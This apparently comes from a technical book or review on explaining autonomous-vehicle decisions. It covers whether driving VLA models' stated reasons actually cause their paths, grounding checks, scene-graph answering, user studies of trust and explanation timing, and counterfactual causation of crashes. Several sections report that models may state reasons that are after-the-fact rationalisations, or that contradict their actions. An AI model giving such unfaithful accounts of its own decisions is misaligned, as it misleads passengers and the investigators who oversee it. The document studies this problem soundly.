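An end-to-end driving system may have no list of objects or braking rule for an investigator to read. Some newer systems produce a sentence with each planned path, such as "stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes in images and text and outputs actions. The sentence it produces is another output of the network and can be wrong about what produced the path, even though it may look like an answer drawn from a BDI agent's trace.

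### How a model turns images into a sentence and a path

Language models process tokens, which are short units of text that the network represents as lists of numbers. To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), engineers convert camera images into tokens of the same form and add a component that outputs a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. In NVIDIA's experiments, the model used two forward-facing cameras, and an image of 448 by 280 pixels became 160 tokens. Its language model receives these tokens along with tokens for the car's recent motion, then produces a short statement of the decision and the reason, one token at a time.

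A smaller network, the action expert, produces the path. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, and equations of motion turn the pairs into positions. For example, a car travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres an hour) with an acceleration of −8 metres per second squared slows to 13.1 metres per second in a tenth of a second.

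NVIDIA trained the model in three stages, using a collection of 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. The model first learned to predict the paths of human drivers. It then learned from 700,000 video clips with written reasons. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it generated its own reasons and paths, and the training program adjusted it towards those with high scores. The score had three parts:

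- another model compared the stated reason with a reference reason and graded it from 0 to 5;
- a rule-based program gave 1 if the stated manoeuvre matched the path, and 0 otherwise;
- a formula penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

People supplied or checked about a tenth of the written reasons, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. The human annotators first watched the 2 seconds before a decision and listed what might matter. They then watched the next 6 seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote the reason. This order kept them from citing a pedestrian who had not yet appeared. However, they did not know what the driver was thinking, so they wrote plausible accounts of someone else's driving, and the model learned to write similar ones.

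NVIDIA acknowledges that a model trained only on such examples may give reasons that cite things not in the scene or contradict its path. It reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of the reasons by 45 percent and their consistency with the path by 37 percent. These gains are less impressive than they sound because the training rewarded the model for much the same qualities that these figures measure.

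### Reported gains and delay

NVIDIA tested whether the written reasons improved the driving by comparing the model with a version that learned only paths. For a small model with 0.5 billion weights, the average error over 6 seconds fell from 0.83 to 0.79 metres on ordinary scenes and from 0.99 to 0.87 metres on difficult ones when it also learned reasons. These figures understate the typical error of both versions, because each produced six paths per scene and NVIDIA counted only the one closest to the human driver's.

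In a simulator, where the model's choices affect what it sees next, the version with reasons left the road 35 percent less often than the simpler version and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. The test had only 75 scenarios, so the 25 percent reduction could mean a drop from 12 close encounters to 9. The other road users also followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car.

Better driving does not prove that the stated reasons are faithful. Learning to write them may have taught the network to pick out the relevant objects, which would improve the path even if the path did not depend on the words.

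In road tests, the model had a total delay of 99 milliseconds. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.4 of the 8 metres to spare in the earlier pedestrian example, and writing a long explanation before acting would use up the rest. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, describes verbose reasoning as too slow for real-time driving, so a model that has to write its reasons before it acts must keep them short.

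### Words after the path, before it, or from a second model

Some models produce the words after the path, or produce both separately from the same internal values, so changing the words cannot change the path. In OmniDrive, for example, the planner does not receive the words, as Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found when they selected models for *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. The text may still be accurate, since it draws on the same images, but the design does not ensure this.

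Other models, including Alpamayo-R1, write the words first and feed them into the planner. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes this design with a formula that, in plain terms, is

p(reason, path | scene) = p(reason | scene) × p(path | reason, scene)

where p is the probability that the model produces an output given what stands after the bar. The scene appears in both factors on the right. The planner can therefore take the path straight from the images and ignore the reason, even though the reason came first. ORION, another driving model, also writes text before it plans, but its planner receives a list of internal values from the language model instead of the words themselves.

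A third option is to have a second model write a commentary from the images and the driving model's path. Engineers can add the second model to any car without affecting how the car drives. But the second model receives only the driving model's inputs and outputs, so the reasons it gives are guesses.

A second program can also check whether the driving model's stated reasons match its path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to do this while the car is moving. A reason such as "nudge left around the truck" refers to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates, so the program needs the positions of the truck and the lane before it can compare the two.

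### Altering the stated reason

Research on language models in general has found that the reasoning a model states may be a rationalisation after the fact. To test this in a driving model, researchers can keep the images fixed, alter the model's words and see whether the path changes. Manalu and colleagues did this with four models, deleting the words, replacing them with meaningless filler, or changing the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right".

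A network may react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. They measured the effect of an edit as

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. A Δ of zero means that the edit moved the path no more than a paraphrase did. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. The table gives their results in metres, along with a separate test of whether the unedited path ended on the side that the words had stated.

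| Model and test set | Words deleted (Δ) | Decision changed (Δ) | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

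AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when their text was removed than when its meaning was changed. In ORION, changing the decision stated in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. A sentence from ORION such as "slow down for the cyclist" is therefore poor evidence of why it slowed down.

Alpamayo-1.5 reacted most to changes in meaning. Changing its stated decision moved the path by 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the sentence had barely more effect than paraphrasing it, probably because the images alone lead to nearly the same path as they do with a correct sentence, while a false sentence shifts it. If so, a false sentence can cause an error even though a correct one contributes very little.

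Whether 0.64 metres is a small effect depends on the decision. For a nudge to the left instead of the right, it could be a good part of the change that the words describe. It is negligible for "keep going" instead of "stop", because a car that continues at 50 kilometres an hour for 6.4 seconds ends up about 77 metres beyond one that brakes hard and stops after 12 metres. The published averages mix both kinds of decision, so they may hide a model whose words affect its steering but not its braking.

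Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between a model's stated reasons and its path. Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5, which had gone through reinforcement learning, and a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had not. When they inserted a decision from another scene, the effect on the path was 0.48 metres for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.07 metres for Alpamayo-R1. However, this is a single comparison. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* examined reinforcement learning in a leading driving model and found a tension between the quality of the reasons and driving performance.

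### Do the words match the path?

The test behind the last column of the table probably exaggerates how often the Alpamayo models state the wrong direction. The column puts it at about half the time, which would make their words about left and right worthless, but the test used only the end point of the path. A car that nudges left around a parked truck normally returns to its lane, so within a few seconds it may be back in line or even slightly to the right. A bend in the road can also shift the end point. A fairer test would compare the words with the first sideways movement, measured from the centre of the lane.

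AutoVLA did much better on direction, with 93 percent agreement between its words and its path on the DriveLM scenes, although the path hardly depended on the words. Both may follow from the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives as part of its input. An instruction to turn left, for example, could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the words influenced the path. The same applies to NVIDIA's consistency score, because a model can score well by describing a path it would have chosen anyway.

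### Altering the scene

Researchers can also edit the images instead of the words. Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had named in its reason, erased it from every camera image along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared about 425 such cases for AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. In their new reasons, the models never treated the erased object as still present, which suggests that they were not inventing the objects they named.

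The path did not always change to match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 stated that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the researchers erased the truck, it stated that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues checked all the cases by hand but did not publish a count of such mismatches, so it is unclear how common they are. The test also can't detect an object that influenced the path but was missing from the stated reason.

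In an earlier experiment, which *Drive the Thoughts* cites, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The path deviated 5.3 times more when the stated reason changed than when it stayed the same. This suggests that a sudden change of reason is a useful warning sign for a program that monitors the car. It does not show that the stated reason affected the path, because a disturbance that alters how the network interprets the scene would change both.

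*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell what matters in a scene. Suppose a car is approaching a green light, with a pedestrian waiting at the crossing and a parked car on the shoulder. The light is the reason the car can proceed, the pedestrian would matter if they stepped into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such distinctions, for example whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red.

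The best of 13 models answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance, which is about 46 percent for this mix of two-option and four-option questions. Driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built on, so driving training seems to have reduced their ability to answer. Models that answered more questions correctly did not tend to produce more accurate paths for the altered scenes. With so few models, only a strong relationship would have been visible, but a buyer can't take good answers as a sign of good driving.

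### Making every claim cite a recorded object

One way to guard against unreliable statements from a model is to require evidence for each one. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first merges camera, laser scanner and radar reports into a single list. The list records each object's identifier, position, speed and class, and which sensors reported it. In one example, the camera reported a van where the laser scanner reported an SUV. The system classified the object as a van, labelled it Veh_12, and kept both original reports in the record.

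A language model then recommends an action and justifies it, and must cite an identifier for every factual claim. For example, "Slow down for the pedestrian near the crosswalk" would have to cite Ped_03. The model next checks its draft against the list and corrects any contradictions. If any remain after a fixed number of attempts, the system halves its stated confidence and marks the answer as unverified.

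Liu and colleagues measured how often the answers agreed with the merged list, averaged over two sets of questions. Agreement was 54 percent when the language model received the raw sensor reports and 78 percent when it received the merged list. Adding the structured reasoning steps raised agreement to 87 percent, and adding the final check raised it to 92 percent. The comparison with raw reports is somewhat unfair, because the language model had not received the list used to score those answers. Even the full system mentioned unlisted objects in 8 percent of its answers.

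An identifier lets an investigator trace a sentence to a detection and from there to the sensors. But the check only compares the words with the list, so "the lane is clear" would pass if every sensor missed a pedestrian. A correct citation shows that the object was on record, but not that it influenced the decision. The process is also slow. In a simpler test, single answers from the merged list took between 2.5 and 4.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 35 to 63 metres. Liu and colleagues tested answers and recommendations but did not have the system drive a car.

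### Answering from a scene graph

A program can answer some questions about a recorded scene without a language model. A scene graph stores objects as points and relations such as "in front of" as links between them. To answer "how many pedestrians are in front of the car?", the program follows a simple rule: select the pedestrians with that link to the car and count them. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries such rules first. If the rules do not cover the question or leave several possible answers, the system passes the question and the relevant part of the graph to a language model.

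The combined system answered 80.6 percent of 5,916 questions correctly, compared with 75.2 percent when the language model GPT-5.4-mini answered all of them. The gain was largest for counting, where accuracy rose from 65 to 76 percent. The average time per question fell from 22 to 15 seconds, which would be fast enough for an investigator but far too slow for a passenger in an emergency.

The researchers built the graphs from human-checked annotations of the scenes, which gave the system perfect perception, yet it still got one question in five wrong. A real detector would introduce errors into the graph, adding to these mistakes. The graph also contains defaults that look like observations. If an annotation does not give a vehicle's motion, for example, the program records the vehicle as stopped. Unless the designers marked such entries as assumed, an investigator who asked whether the van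 was moving could get a confident "no" that was not based on sensor data.

The questions in this test are about what was in the scene, not why a car acted. A scene graph can help check the facts in an explanation, but the decision layer would have to add its goals and choices to the graph before anyone could use it to find the reason for an action.

### What the text is worth to a passenger and to an investigator

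A passenger can understand the sentence quickly and easily. The tests with erased objects suggest that when the sentence mentions something, the network has probably detected it. The sentence is less reliable as a guide to what the car will do next. A carmaker could avoid part of this problem by using ordinary code to describe the manoeuvre ("slowing down and moving left") from the planned path, and using the model only to give the reason.

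An investigator can use a model's stated reason as a lead. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian after recording "slow down for the pedestrian" while its planned path continued at full speed. The network probably registered the pedestrian, so the investigator would look for why the path didn't match the sentence. If the sentence was "keep lane because the road is clear", a missed detection is more likely. A sentence that mentions only a traffic light gives little indication of whether the network registered the pedestrian. NVIDIA's annotators included only the factors behind the decision, so a model trained on their annotations may leave out a pedestrian that it has registered.

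The investigator can test the lead by running the same software on the recorded images with the sentence deleted or changed, and again with the pedestrian erased. The recorder must therefore save the exact words and the random numbers the model started from when it generated the path. At ten decisions a second, a 100-byte sentence and 128 random numbers of 4 bytes each take about 22 megabytes an hour, less than a third of the space needed for the decision records described earlier.

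## Whether explanations help users

Unlike an investigator, a passenger cannot test a car's stated reason by rerunning the software, and can judge it only by what they see through the window. Explanations may also build less trust than many designers assume. In a survey reported in *What's Happening* (2025), a paper on software that explains a car's actions to its passengers, 27 of 30 people predicted that their trust would improve significantly if the car could explain itself. Winikoff found no such gain when he gave explanations to some people and withheld them from others.

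### Trust and correct reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is behaviour, such as following a robot's advice or not pressing the brake. Reliance is correct when the person accepts the system's right decisions and steps in when it is wrong.

Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions, 90 right and 10 wrong, and its operator can accept or overrule each one. The table gives invented figures for an operator who receives no explanations, persuasive explanations, or explanations that help reveal mistakes.

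| Explanations | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 68 of 100 |
| Persuasive | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 82 of 100 |
| Revealing | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 89 of 100 |

The persuasive explanations increase trust, and they also improve the overall result because the robot is usually right. But the operator lets through nine errors instead of five, which is worse overall if an error means hitting a drum of radioactive waste. A questionnaire about trust might give the same result for the persuasive and the revealing explanations. An experiment can distinguish them only if it includes wrong decisions by the robot and records what people do about them.

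### Winikoff's experiment

Winikoff recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of 161 responses, he discarded 30 from people who failed an attention check and 27 from people who answered two sets of trust questions inconsistently, which left 104. The second filter is a weakness because it selects people by their answers on trust, the main outcome.

Participants read six short scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping a search-and-rescue team. Each scenario described a situation and what the machine did. One group also received the full explanation, another received the contrastive explanation, which keeps only the reasons for choosing the action over a particular alternative, and a third received none. The reported averages imply group sizes of 35, 34 and 35.

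After each scenario, participants rated their trust and said whether the system had done what it should. Those given an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their understanding. Participants completed a longer trust questionnaire after the third scenario for each machine. At the end, everyone compared the two explanations for all six scenarios on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the full one) to 5 (strongly prefer the contrastive one).

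| What the machine did | Reasons in full answer | Reasons in contrastive answer | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | 1: they were at home | Contrastive (median 4) |
| Robot mixed by hand | 3 | 1: it had no mixer | Contrastive (median 4) |
| Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | 4 | 1: it had a spatula | Full (median 2) |
| Drone flew towards a charging station | 4 | 1: it was not there yet | Full (median 2) |
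| Drone handed over supplies | 7 | 3: it had arrived, held the supplies and had not yet delivered them | No clear preference |
| Drone flew towards the depot | 7 | 2: it was not there and held no supplies | No clear preference |

People preferred the full answer in two cases because the software compared the action with an alternative that few of them would have had in mind. For the pancake, it compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, so the answer left out that the first side was ready. For the drone, the alternative was to charge the battery, so the answer left out that the battery was low. These results support Winikoff's recommendation that the user state the alternative.

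Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.04).

Winikoff gives no standardised effect sizes for these differences, but we can estimate them roughly from the p values and group sizes. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with contrastive explanations would trust the pancake robot more than the other person would about 68 percent of the time, and the drone about 64 percent of the time, counting ties as half. With no effect, both figures would be 50 percent. The effect is moderate for the robot and somewhat smaller for the drone.

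The other comparisons were weaker. Ratings of quality and detail did not differ significantly in any scenario. In the first two scenarios, people given contrastive explanations were more confident that the robot had acted correctly, but they reported better understanding only in the second (p = 0.04). The finding on understanding is very weak, because one such result among six independent tests would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

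People given no explanation had median trust scores of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Both scores fell between those for the contrastive and full explanations and did not differ significantly from either. However, in the spatula and charging scenarios, people given no explanation were significantly more confident that the machine had acted correctly than people given the full explanation.

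The wording of the full explanations may account for part of this result. In the first scenario, the robot said that it had not collected the ingredients, that it had not collected everything it needed, and that it wanted to collect everything it needed. In the last two scenarios, the drone cited the task of guiding a rescuer, although it had agreed to deliver supplies. These explanations were poor as well as long, and the mistaken task may have reduced trust in the drone.

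The group without explanations could also infer some of the robot's reasons. The description of the second scenario states that the robot has no mixer, so anyone could work out why it mixed by hand. Winikoff mentions that Kaptein and colleagues likewise found people less willing to follow a system's recommendation when it came with an explanation, and suspected that this was because the explanation repeated what people already knew. The experiment is therefore good evidence that redundant explanations do not help, but much weaker evidence about explanations from a robot whose user doesn't know what it has detected.

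Both machines acted sensibly throughout, so higher trust was appropriate, but the experiment can't show whether explanations would have exposed a mistake. An earlier driving study by Omeiza, Web and colleagues (2021), which Winikoff cites, came closer to testing this. People who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they did not understand the car significantly better.

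### Goals, conditions and length

People often prefer explanations that mention a goal. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small experiments with this result, one by Broekens and colleagues with 30 participants and one by Stange and Kopp with 38. Broekens and colleagues also found that some actions are better explained by the conditions that allowed them. Stange and Kopp warned that their goal-based explanations were longer and more detailed than the others, which may be why people liked them.

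A larger study examined the kind of reason separately from its length. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people 5- to 15-second animations of driving scenes, viewed from above. Participants responded to several prompts about a blue car's actions, including why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, how the scene had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of their explanations.

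Explanations of the first two kinds scored higher for quality than descriptions of a changed scene, even after controlling for length. The advantage was small, with regression coefficients of about 0.1. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the explanation seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions. The explanation that a car stopped at a crossing to obey the law and protect pedestrians averaged 4.8 out of 5, while "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" averaged 2 for the same stop. Whether the writers thought the car was self-driving made no detectable difference.

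These findings are compatible with Winikoff's, because the prompt about goals was itself contrastive. The low-rated explanations described what the car would have done in a different scene, for example one without pedestrians. A designer can reasonably include the goal of an action unless the user already knows it. In Winikoff's second scenario, participants already knew that the robot's goal was to make pancakes, and they preferred the answer that left this out.

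The number of relevant facts in an explanation probably matters more than the number of words, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about length. Gyevnar and colleagues found that longer explanations received better ratings, but these probably came from people who had put in more effort. Winikoff's full explanations included goals and conditions that readers could take for granted. Neither study put anyone under time pressure, so they don't show how much detail is too much in an emergency.

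Gyevnar and colleagues also improved on the usual question about trust by asking participants to rate whether an explanation let them judge when to trust the car and when not to. The kind of explanation made very little difference to the ratings, with coefficients of about 0.04. The ratings still measure only whether participants thought they could judge this.

The information people want may depend on their work. Luckcuck and colleagues report that Taylor and colleagues interviewed 16 nuclear industry stakeholders, presenting them with scenarios and asking what information they would need. Such interviews help designers decide which facts a robot must be able to report, but they don't test whether those facts improve anyone's decisions.

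### When the reason is wrong

A false reason can do harm whether or not the user notices it. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people can notice. They showed 232 people videos of a simulated car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person watched nine scenarios in three versions. The car drove the same way in all three, but its explanation changed. In one version the explanation was accurate, in another it described the action correctly but gave a wrong reason, and in the third it got both wrong.

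Errors lowered every rating, including comfort with relying on the car and confidence in its driving ability, and more serious errors lowered them more. The dissertation *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* reports the same experiment, so it is not independent evidence.

The participants had reason to mark down a car that drove well but gave a wrong explanation. If the explanation reflects how the car made its decision, an error in it means the car misjudged the situation, and the next such error might cause a crash. But if a separate model writes the commentary, its mistakes are not evidence about how well the car drives. Passengers can't tell which kind of system the car uses, so poor commentary can make them distrust a car that drives safely.

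The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. Two-thirds of the videos contained an error, and participants could compare an accurate version of each scene with two false ones. A passenger who hears one wrong reason in a month of driving may not notice it. But the participants risked nothing, and a wrong reason during a near miss on a real road might affect a passenger more than one in a video.

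Users who don't notice that an explanation is wrong may trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. Luckcuck and colleagues report that Stange and Kopp's study of a social robot found that explanations can make up for mildly undesirable behaviour. This is welcome when the behaviour is harmless, but it could also keep an operator from reporting a fault.

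Fluent wording adds to the danger because it doesn't show whether a reason is true. A passenger who hears "slowing for the cyclist", looks up and sees a cyclist will believe the explanation, even if the cyclist had no influence on the car's path.

Explanations that accurately reveal a system's weaknesses may also reduce trust, as they should. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode in a driving simulator while the car explained its actions aloud. Vague explanations mentioned only a "vehicle", while specific ones named the type and so exposed perception errors, such as classifying a van as a bus. Passengers who heard more of these errors felt less safe and more anxious.

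The paper is inconsistent about whether passengers felt less safe with vague explanations than with specific ones. According to its abstract, they did, but according to its introduction, specificity had no significant effect on perceived safety. The finding about the number of errors is clearer.

A designer who wants calm passengers could make the car's explanations vague. That may be acceptable if the errors this hides are harmless, such as mistaking a van for a bus, since the car should stop for both. But vague explanations would be equally reassuring from a car that confuses pedestrians with shadows. Whether the extra anxiety caused by specific explanations is harmful or useful depends on how often the errors they reveal lead to bad decisions, which Omeiza and colleagues did not set out to measure. A sensible compromise is to give the passenger the vague explanation and record the specific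 one for engineers.

### Timing and overload

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested whether a car should speak as soon as something happens. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 wore a headset and rode in a simulated driverless car while they watched the road or used a phone. Under one policy, the car announced all six kinds of event immediately. Under the other, it announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, delayed two messages by 20 seconds and kept silent about three events. Whenever the car spoke, it used the same recordings under both policies.

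| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Always immediate | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust | 4.95 | 4.96 |

The selective policy interrupted people much less and had no overall effect on trust. It was less useful because of the cases where the car gave no message. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, usefulness averaged 4.71 with a message and 2.39 without one. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because people had no message to find useful, but participants also wished for confirmation that the car had noticed the event. The two delayed messages, about a longer journey time and a blocked drop-off point, were not significantly less useful than immediate ones.

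This supports a modest rule that the car should hold a message until the passenger reaches a pause, if the message is not urgent and will still be useful later. The evidence comes from only two kinds of event. Small differences in the ratings should also be treated with caution, because the interruption ratings for the emergency vehicle differed by 0.56 points between the two policies even though both played the same message at the same moment.

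Passengers with little prior trust in automated vehicles tended to prefer the car that always spoke, while those with more trust tended to prefer the one that spoke selectively. The correlation between prior trust and the difference in appropriateness ratings was 0.79, which is very high for this kind of study. The same amount and frequency of messages is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. Some participants suggested that the car briefly acknowledge important events and give details later, but Hamid and colleagues did not test this.

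The advice to shorten explanations in an emergency has much less support. It is plausible, because people read or act less well when they do both at once, but Luckcuck and colleagues recommend it without having tested it. The simulator scenario with the emergency vehicle did not test it either, because the passengers had nothing to decide.

The closest evidence comes from a driving simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, which Kaufman and colleagues summarise. Drivers heard messages about how the car was acting, why, or both. They drove more safely when they heard both but preferred to hear only the reason, so designers who followed drivers' preferences would have chosen a less safe message. The shortest message may not be the safest either. Designers need to test emergency messages by measuring how quickly and correctly people respond.

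### From written scenarios to a moving vehicle

None of these five experiments recorded whether people stepped in when the system was wrong and left it alone when it was right.

| Study | What people experienced | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | Written scenarios | Trust, preference, perceived understanding, belief that the action was right |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | Short animations seen from above | Ratings of explanations |
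| Kaufman and colleagues | Videos of 10 to 30 seconds | Comfort, preference for control, satisfaction, confidence in the driving |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Virtual-reality rides | Perceived safety, anxiety, wish to take over, eye movements |
| Hamid and colleagues | Virtual-reality rides | Interruption, appropriateness, trust, usefulness, pupil size |

Winikoff's finding about unexpected alternatives probably applies to vehicles too, because an answer to the wrong question is unhelpful in any setting, and a passenger alarmed by a sudden stop has less patience for one. His finding that explanations brought no clear benefit applies poorly to vehicles, because his participants read an accurate description of each situation. A passenger looking at a phone may not know why the car braked, and a remote operator may see only what the robot's cameras show.

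Results about the length of written explanations apply only partly to spoken ones in a car. A reader can skip the dull items in a list or go back to an important one, but a passenger has to listen in order and may miss the end. Extra words should therefore do more harm in a car than on a page. The simulators come closer to a real ride because the passenger's attention is divided, but nobody in them can be hurt. Almost all of the people in the study by Hamid and colleagues were also new to virtual reality, and a first ride may hold their attention more than a daily commute would.

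Researchers could measure correct reliance in a simulator by giving passengers a stop button and making the car misjudge some events. The main difficulty would be running enough trials. In the study by Hamid and colleagues, 41 people experienced 12 events each, or 492 in total. If the car misjudged one event in ten, there would be only about 49 errors to catch. If these were split evenly between two kinds of explanation, a difference between catching 50 percent and 70 percent of them could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need several times as many rides, or a car that fails unrealistically often, which passengers would learn to distrust.

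## Finding the cause of a failure by rerunning it

An investigator with a working copy of a car's software can look for the cause of a crash by changing something in the scene, such as removing a parked van, and rerunning the software to see whether the crash still happens. A crash can have several causes, and the simplest test sometimes misses all of them.

### The "but for" test

According to the "but for" test, A is a cause of B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. Elimelech and colleagues, who study failures of whole vehicles, trace the test to the philosopher David Lewis, and courts use a similar one. For example, if a car hits a pedestrian near a parked van, and a rerun without the van ends safely, the van was a cause of the collision.

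The test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. Suppose a delivery robot hits a barrel that has a second barrel right behind it. If an engineer removes the first barrel and reruns the scenario, the robot crashes into the second. By the test, the first barrel was not a cause of the original crash, even though the robot hit it.

Rerunning a failure with one fault corrected also gives the wrong answer when either of two faults would have caused it alone. Suppose a car brakes only if its camera and radar both report an obstacle, and in thick fog both miss a pedestrian. Correcting only one sensor doesn't prevent the crash, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

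The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory called actual causality that handles both cases. It describes an event as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. For the crash in fog, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations are

brake = camera × radar

crash = 1 − brake

Both sensors were at 0. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates the variables that depend on it. Setting only the camera to 1 leaves the crash at 1, but setting both sensors to 1 changes it to 0. The smallest change that prevents the crash involves both sensors, so each is at least part of the cause. Versions of the theory differ on whether each also counts as a cause by itself. In a similar case, two arsonists each drop a match that would have burned down the forest on its own, and Elimelech and colleagues say that each arsonist counts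 as a cause.

In the two-barrel case, the theory lets the analyst hold other facts as they actually were while removing a barrel. The robot never hit the second barrel. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the first barrel, the robot doesn't crash, so the first barrel was a cause. Removing the second barrel makes no difference whichever facts the analyst holds fixed, so the second barrel was not a cause.

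This works in theory, but a realistic simulation can't have the robot pass through a barrel that stands in its way. An engineer can get the same answer by describing the outcome more narrowly, as "hit the first barrel" instead of "crashed".

### The smallest scene that reproduces the crash

Elimelech and colleagues apply the theory without examining the internal workings of the controller, the software that drives the car. They use a simulated car on a track with round obstacles. A neural network receives a laser scan of the area ahead and sets the car's acceleration and steering. After a crash, a program removes some of the obstacles, runs the car again from the same starting point and checks whether it crashes in the same way.

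Let A be the set of all obstacles in the original scene, and let R(S) be the outcome of a run with only the obstacles in S. A set E is a sufficient explanation of the crash if

R(E) = R(A)

and no smaller set inside E also gives this outcome. The definition is the same as for the sufficient pixel sets described earlier, with obstacles in place of pixels and a whole drive in place of a label. But a drive unfolds over time, which requires two additional rules.

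Only obstacles the car observed can be part of an explanation. If the car crashes early on, the obstacles at the far end of the track cannot have influenced it. Elimelech and colleagues still keep unobserved obstacles in their model because these can rule out a candidate explanation. When an obstacle near the start is removed, the car may drive on and hit one it never reached in the original run.

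The other rule is that the type of failure must stay the same, which Elimelech and colleagues define by the obstacle that the car hits. In one of their examples, the car still crashes after they remove the second obstacle, but in a different place. A program that recorded only "crash" or "no crash" would count this run as a reproduction and explain the wrong accident. If the program required exactly the same path, almost any removal would shift the car by a few millimetres, so only the full scene would count as a reproduction.

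Investigators have to choose which outcomes count as the same event, and the explanation depends on that choice. For a road accident, the criterion "hit the same pedestrian" would group a collision at 50 kilometres an hour with a light touch at 5.

The shape and width of the track stay fixed, because a track without a width makes no sense. Every explanation therefore implicitly includes them, so the full answer is "these three obstacles, on this track".

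### How many reruns it takes

With n observed obstacles, there are 2ⁿ sets to test. An exhaustive search runs the simulator on all of them and is certain to find the smallest explanation. Elimelech and colleagues also offer a guided search that tries promising sets first:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles in a fixed number of sample runs, and note which removals change the outcome.
2. Give an obstacle a score of 1 if removing it alone changed the outcome, ½ if one other obstacle had to go with it, ⅓ if two others did, and so on.
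3. Starting from none of the candidate obstacles, put them back in order of score until the original crash returns.
4. Test every subset of the obstacles on the track, in case some of them are unnecessary.

They compared the two searches on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the medians.

| Obstacles | Size of smallest explanation | Runs, exhaustive | Runs, guided with 100 samples | Runs, guided with 200 samples | Runs, guided with 300 samples |
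|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

The guided search always found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search. With 200 samples and 15 obstacles, it needed about a third as many runs. With 6 obstacles, however, the samples alone took more than three times as many runs as the exhaustive search. Taking too few samples can also increase the total number of runs. With 100 samples and 15 obstacles, the scores were so rough that the last step had a large set of obstacles to work through. With 200 samples, leaving out that step reduced the total to 207 runs, but the median explanation then contained 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

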